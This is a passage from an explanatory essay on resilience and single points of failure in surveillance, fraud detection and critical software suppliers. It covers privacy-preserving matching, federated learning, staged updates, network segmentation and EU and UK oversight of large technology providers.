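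The table leaves out the surveillance system's dependence on other systems, and attackers who wait for it to fail. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) argues that civilization may be in danger even if nobody ever draws a black ball. It suggests that if technology develops indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

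Manheim begins with systems that need every part to work, such as a surgery that depended on ten organizations. Each added part makes such a system more likely to fail. Modern farms depend on satellites, chips and remote servers, while older farms needed little more than a family, a blacksmith and draft animals.

Collapse would also require that people be unable to go back to simpler systems, that failures be rare enough for complexity to grow beyond what anyone could repair, and that failures spread from system to system or strike many at once through a shared point of failure. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, for instance, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory.

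Manheim concedes that these are assumptions, and that engineers can design resilience into systems, as they have with computer networks. The world recovered from the CrowdStrike outage within weeks. But preventive policing does nothing to prevent a collapse that nobody intends. A worldwide surveillance system would depend on the same chips, power and networks as everything else, so a collapse could disable it when people had most reason to fear an attack. The system's success could also create the rare failures that Manheim worries about, since decades without an attack would give governments little reason to maintain other defenses.

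Evidence about whether safeguards displace each other comes mostly from other fields. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car-safety rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers took more risks. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that seat-belt laws had saved lives and that drivers had not become noticeably more reckless.

Flood defenses are a less reassuring comparison. After a hurricane in 1965, the US government built new levees around New Orleans, and developers built houses on the low land behind them. Raymond Burby argued in 2006 that the levees had encouraged this development, which Hurricane Katrina flooded in 2005. Worldwide surveillance is probably more like a levee than a seat belt. Drivers are reminded of danger every day, but people behind a levee may go forty years without a flood, and politicians gain little by preparing for one.

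Existing surveillance programs provide less evidence about whether surveillance displaces other safeguards. The FBI kept finding suspects by ordinary methods while the NSA collected phone records, but nobody had told the FBI that those records would catch nearly every plotter. Safeguards can also weaken even when surveillance doesn't displace them. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to replace the federal rules on DNA screening within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

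Nuclear inspections once gave governments a false sense of security. In the 1980s, international inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret weapons program elsewhere in the country. Governments then gave inspectors more powers to look for undeclared sites. They had time to fix the problem because Iraq had not finished a bomb. If a technology let one person kill billions, the first sign that surveillance had failed could be the attack itself.

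## Can defenders share information without creating a single point of failure?

A bank or a police force can survive some missed attacks, so it can give up a little accuracy to reduce the worst-case damage. Several designs keep part of the benefit of pooling information while spreading out the data, the model or the power to act.

### Keeping less in the center

The simplest way to make a central store less dangerous is to delete records sooner. If a store takes in a million payment records a day and keeps them for five years, as the NSA did with call records, a thief finds about 1.8 billion. If it keeps them for 90 days, the thief finds 90 million, a twentieth as many. The reduction is smaller if the thief stays hidden for eleven months, like the intruders at OPM, and copies new records as they arrive. That thief would get about a fifth as many records from the 90-day store as from the five-year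 one.

Short retention works best for copies of records that exist elsewhere. International standards require banks to keep their own transaction records for at least five years, so investigators could still ask the banks for older ones. Short retention mainly weakens fraud models, which learn from past cases. The store could keep confirmed frauds and delete the rest, but it would lose old payments that nobody had yet recognized as part of a laundering scheme.

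A government can also leave records with their holders and send them queries instead of keeping a central copy. American phone companies kept the call records under the 2015 law, though the NSA could still obtain hundreds of millions of them in a year. This design removes the central store, but someone who took over the query system could still query every holder at once. However, each holder can limit and log the queries it answers, so the system has several alarms, whereas Denmark's register had none that worked.

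### Matching records without reading them

Sometimes investigators need only the few records that several lists have in common. The FBI once collected the records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three banks during robberies. Only one phone had been near all three, and its owner was one of the robbers. The FBI also received the numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people.

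*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) describes a way to find a phone number that appears on several lists without revealing the other numbers. The method is a form of private set intersection. Three agencies have to take part, and each holds its own secret key.

In a toy version, phone numbers are whole numbers from 1 to 22, and the three agencies choose the secret powers 3, 5 and 7. Each agency in turn raises every entry to its own power, divides by 23 and keeps only the remainder. Phone number 9 becomes 16, then 6, then 3.

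| Crime scene | Phones nearby | Entries after all three agencies' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 4, 9, 17 | 2, 3, 11 |
| Bank B | 5, 7, 9 | 15, 19, 3 |
| Bank C | 6, 8, 9 | 12, 13, 3 |

The agencies never see the middle column. Each phone number starts with a separate layer of encryption for each agency, and an agency removes its own layer only as it applies its secret power. The agencies can take their turns in any order, and the same phone always ends up as the same value. Only the value 3 appears in all three lists, so the agencies reverse their steps for that entry alone, using the powers 15, 9 and 19, and get phone 9. A real system replaces 23 with a prime number hundreds of digits long, because with 23 anyone could try all 22 possibilities.

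If far more phones match than the agencies expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read the matches. The method is fast enough for police work. Comparing 150,000 encrypted records took 10.5 minutes on three servers, down from nearly two hours for the version that Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum proposed earlier in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*.

The same researchers adapted the idea to tracing a suspect's phone contacts. If each person has 30 contacts, tracing three steps out reaches about 27,000 people. The phone companies keep their own records and return only encrypted numbers, which the agencies can compare with other encrypted lists. Someone whose number appears on only one list stays anonymous.

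The encrypted store, the agencies' keys and the software remain central. If each agency had an independent 1% chance per year of having its key stolen, a thief would get all three about once in a million years. If all three ran the same software, and it had a 0.1% chance per year of a flaw that exposed every key, the risk would be a thousand times higher. The method also can't detect fake lists. An agency that submitted a list containing only one person's number could learn whether that person had been at the other two scenes, so the agencies need to check where each list came from.

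### Training a model without pooling the records

Matching works when investigators know what to compare, but a fraud model has to learn patterns. Panth and Nigam (2026) point out in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* that criminals spread their transactions across dozens of banks because no single bank can see the whole pattern. In federated learning, each bank trains a copy of a shared model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server averages the changes and returns the improved model, and the banks repeat the process.

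Tests suggest that federated learning keeps most of the benefit of pooling data. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026) rated models by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that were correct. A model trained on pooled data scored 0.925, a federated model scored 0.903, and models that institutions trained alone averaged 0.643, so federated learning kept about 92% of the gain from pooling. Sharing was especially valuable in this test because each institution's own data contained only some types of fraud.

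The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, used artificial transactions to compare more designs in *Project Aurora*. The last column compares each design with fixed rules at banks that share no information.

| Design | Money launderers found | Reduction in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One center for all countries | about 75% | 80% |
| A center in each country, with countries sharing model changes | 70% | over 75% |
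| No centers, with banks sharing only model changes | slightly under 70% | 40% |
| A center in each country, with no sharing between them | about 60% | close to 80% |

The fully decentralized design found more launderers than the separate national centers, so seeing across borders mattered more than having the records in one place. But it had three times as many false alarms as the single center, and it could miss links between launderers at different banks. Banks encrypted account details and added random noise to payment data before sending them to the centers, but anyone with the decryption keys could still identify people.

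Swift (2025), the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, reported that a federated model was twice as good at spotting known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. Swift ran its trials with 13 banks and ten million artificial transactions, and plans a second phase with real ones. Until someone publishes results on real payments, nobody knows how much of the gain will remain when records are messy and criminals adapt.

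Federated learning lets banks keep their data separate, but every bank ends up with the same model and so the same blind spots, unless it adds a model of its own. The BIS also warns that an attacker might reconstruct records from the model updates banks send, and that the banks still have to trust the central server.

A dishonest member is another danger. Suppose ten banks each send a change to one value in the model. Nine send a change of about 1, but an attacker controls the tenth and sends −50, which lowers the average to −4.1. If the server discards the highest and lowest changes before averaging, the result is about 1 again. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) combines this precaution with random noise that hides individual customers, and explains that the two conflict because noise scatters the honest changes, so a harmful one no longer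 stands out.

Methods that hide each bank's changes from the server have a similar drawback because, according to Panth and Nigam, they give the server no proof that the changes are well formed. The FLARE experiment assumed that every member was honest, so its good scores are weak evidence that the model would hold up if an attacker took over a bank.

### Fallbacks that don't need the model

A bank that buys models from different makers relies less on any single model. By the earlier estimate, a second model from another family catches well over half of what the first one misses. It also adds cost and false alarms, and it doesn't help if the bank loses its connection to both providers.

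A fixed rule, such as India's proposed one-hour delay on larger transfers, can run on a bank's own computers without a model or an outside provider. A bank could use the delay only when its fraud model stops responding, and let small payments through. It needs to choose this fallback in advance, because staff would otherwise have to decide during an outage whether to stop all payments or let them all through unchecked.

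Switching to a backup does not always restore service quickly. The European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), from the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, describes the failure of a storage component in February 2025 in T2, the system that settles large payments between European banks. The central banks that run T2 switched to a second site, but the system was still down for about ten hours, during which staff had to confirm that the data was intact. Some salaries and pensions arrived late.

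In April, a blackout hit Spain and Portugal. Major banks' data centers kept running on generators, but customers couldn't reach them because internet connections failed and card terminals ran out of battery. The banks had protected their own computers but not the connections and terminals that customers needed for every payment method except cash.

### Releasing updates in stages

CrowdStrike sent its faulty file to millions of computers at once. In a staged release, a provider first sends an update to a small group of computers, watches for crashes, and withdraws it automatically if too many fail.

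Staging updates delays protection for the computers that get them later. Suppose a provider updates 1% of a million computers immediately, another 10% after an hour and the rest after two hours. If it catches a bad update in the first hour, 10,000 computers crash instead of a million. But if an attack is breaking into 100 unprotected computers an hour, the delay allows about 188 extra break-ins. If one update in 5,000 is bad, releasing every update at once would crash an average of 200 computers per update, which is close to the number of extra break-ins. Few updates protect against attacks that fast, so staging is the better default.

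In emergencies, providers are tempted to skip the stages of a rollout. On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, sent its machines an oversized file for its bot-detection model. The file crashed the software that handled customers' traffic, and many sites were down for several hours. On December 5, Cloudflare rushed out a change to protect customers from a newly announced flaw, using a channel that reached its whole network within seconds. The change caused a second outage, which lasted about 25 minutes.

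Releasing updates in stages protects better against accidents than against attackers who control the update channel. The malicious code in SolarWinds' updates waited up to two weeks before contacting the attackers, so a trial of a few hours would have found nothing wrong.

### What CrowdStrike and Microsoft changed

CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules to groups of customers in stages. Its vice president Adam Meyers told Congress that the company watches each group for problems and can roll back a release before it reaches more customers, SecurityWeek reports. CrowdStrike also asked two outside security companies to review its code, according to Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Will Give Customers Control Over Falcon Sensor Updates*.

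CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) lists further changes. Falcon can detect when a computer keeps crashing and put it into a safe mode without a technician. Customers can schedule updates separately for test machines, office computers and critical systems, or lock a system to one version of the rules. These claims come from the company itself, and only another bad update would show how well the changes work.

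When customers can choose when to update, each would rather let others try an update first, but if everyone waits, nobody finds the fault. CrowdStrike's early groups therefore need members who accept some risk on behalf of the rest. A customer who keeps a critical system on an old version goes without the newest detection rules.

Microsoft has tried to make each failure smaller and easier to repair. Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) says that since April 2025, antivirus makers have had to meet new requirements to keep running drivers in Windows. Microsoft also requires them to release updates gradually, according to CIO Dive. In the summer of 2025, Microsoft gave some of them a trial platform for running their products outside the kernel, where a fault would crash only the antivirus program.

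Moving security products out of the kernel could take years, and about a dozen companies are working with Microsoft on it. Experts told CIO Dive that a product outside the kernel has less visibility into the system and runs more slowly. It might detect a malicious program only after the program has finished, and malware can attack it with the same privileges it has. CrowdStrike says that kernel access remains critical, but that it will adopt equally effective alternatives. ESET's Tony Anscombe expects some products to stay in the kernel while others leave.

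Microsoft also released a tool in August 2025 that can send a repair to computers too damaged to start Windows. It might have saved technicians from visiting machines one by one in July 2024. But it is also a new central channel for changing computers whose usual protections aren't running, so Microsoft has to guard it as carefully as any update system.

### Walls inside the network

Limiting what each tool can do reduces the harm if attackers take it over. Microsoft's rules for AI agents in Windows give each agent its own account, restrict it to resources the user has granted, and require a trusted signature that Microsoft can revoke. An agent with those limits would be less useful for reaching other systems than the internal AI tool that the Binance thieves used. The rules were still mostly in preview in late 2025, and they make agents less convenient, so users will be tempted to grant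 broad access.

Organizations can also divide a network into segments with guarded connections between them. Suppose an intruder who gets into a company's undivided network can reach all 1,000 of its computers. If the company divides them into ten equal segments, and the intruder has a 5% chance of getting from the first into each of the others, the intruder reaches 145 computers on average. A security product with administrator rights in every segment undoes this protection, because whoever takes it over can reach all of them.

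The shipping company Maersk survived NotPetya partly because a power cut had disconnected its office in Ghana. About 150 of Maersk's servers kept copies of the records that controlled who could log in, and they constantly updated one another. NotPetya wiped all of them except the one in Ghana, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in Wired. Maersk had planned for one server to fail, but not for all of them to fail from the same cause. Keeping a copy offline protects against this, as long as someone checks that it still works.

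Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said shipping volume fell by only 20% during the ten days it took to rebuild the network, because employees did much of the work by hand. Staff who have never worked without a system will probably do worse, so some organizations rehearse outages. Netflix goes further with a program that shuts down its servers at random during working hours, which forces its engineers to build services that keep running. A bank could turn off its fraud model for one branch or a small share of payments, though it would have to accept some extra fraud during the exercise.

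### Rules for the biggest providers

Individual banks can't make a cloud company segment its network or release updates in stages. The EU and Britain have therefore given financial regulators powers over the largest technology suppliers.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025. Regulators collected financial firms' mandatory registers of technology contracts, then judged how important each supplier was and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On November 18, 2025, they designated 19 companies as critical, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also includes data-center companies, network operators and makers of specialized financial software.

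In Britain, the Treasury designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties. Regulators began overseeing them on July 13, 2026, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The companies must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents. Financial firms remain responsible for their own contingency plans under both regimes.

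The EU's overseers can demand information, inspect a provider and recommend changes. A provider that won't cooperate faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months (law text reproduced by Springlex, 2022). The total is at most about half a percent of a year's turnover. The penalty doesn't apply to a provider that cooperates but rejects a recommendation, though national regulators can eventually tell banks to stop using its service.

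The lists also have gaps. Cloudflare's first outage happened on the day the EU published its list, and Cloudflare wasn't on it. Anthropic and OpenAI aren't on it either. EU officials said in December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). DORA also excludes suppliers that serve only firms active in a single member state, so a national fraud-scoring service like India's could fall outside it.

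Many of the designated companies are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. In October 2025, a fault at an Amazon data-center region in Virginia disrupted British banks. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites that outage as evidence that British finance depends heavily on a few suppliers. A London regulator can question Amazon's European subsidiary about such a fault, but the people who can prevent it work elsewhere.

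### Are separate systems harder to protect?

The main objection to all these designs is that they give defenders more to look after. In a federated system with 13 banks, if each bank's part has a 2% chance of a break-in per year, there is a 23% chance per year of at least one break-in. The intruder would get only that bank's records, but could also try to poison the shared model. All 13 banks would have to fix any fault in the protocol, and organizations often take months to install a fix. The insurance claims on email support this objection, since companies that ran their own servers did worst.

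European incident reports are inconclusive. Financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025. System failure was a cause of about half, and 29% came from a failure at a supplier or other outside company. A firm that runs its own systems can still have failures. But many small banks use the same large suppliers, and the European Supervisory Authorities note that one failure at such a supplier can produce dozens of related incidents. Each affected firm files its own report, so the 29% figure overstates how often suppliers fail but gives a fair idea of how often their failures affect banks.

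Separate suppliers may also depend on the same company. Suppose a bank uses two security providers, and each is down 0.5% of the time because of its own faults. If they fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time. But if both need the same login service, and it is down 0.1% of the time, the bank loses both about 0.1% of the time, forty times as often as it expected. A second provider still helps, because a bank with only one would be unprotected about 0.6% of the time, nearly six times as often as with two.

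Attackers can also exploit a shared login service. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins to the email accounts of about 22 organizations, including the US Commerce Department. Separate mailboxes didn't protect these organizations because they all accepted logins signed with the same key.

A bank often can't see these overlaps, since a supplier's contracts with its own suppliers are private. Alexander (2026) reports in *EU clearing houses pressured to diversify cloud vendors* that clearing houses, which guarantee trades between financial firms, are under pressure to use more than one cloud company. A second cloud company adds little protection if the systems on both clouds rely on the same login service. The EU's contract registers could help find such overlaps, because regulators can compare thousands of firms' suppliers at once. The European Supervisory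 Authorities plan to combine the registers with the incident reports. That would show which shared suppliers have already caused failures at many firms.
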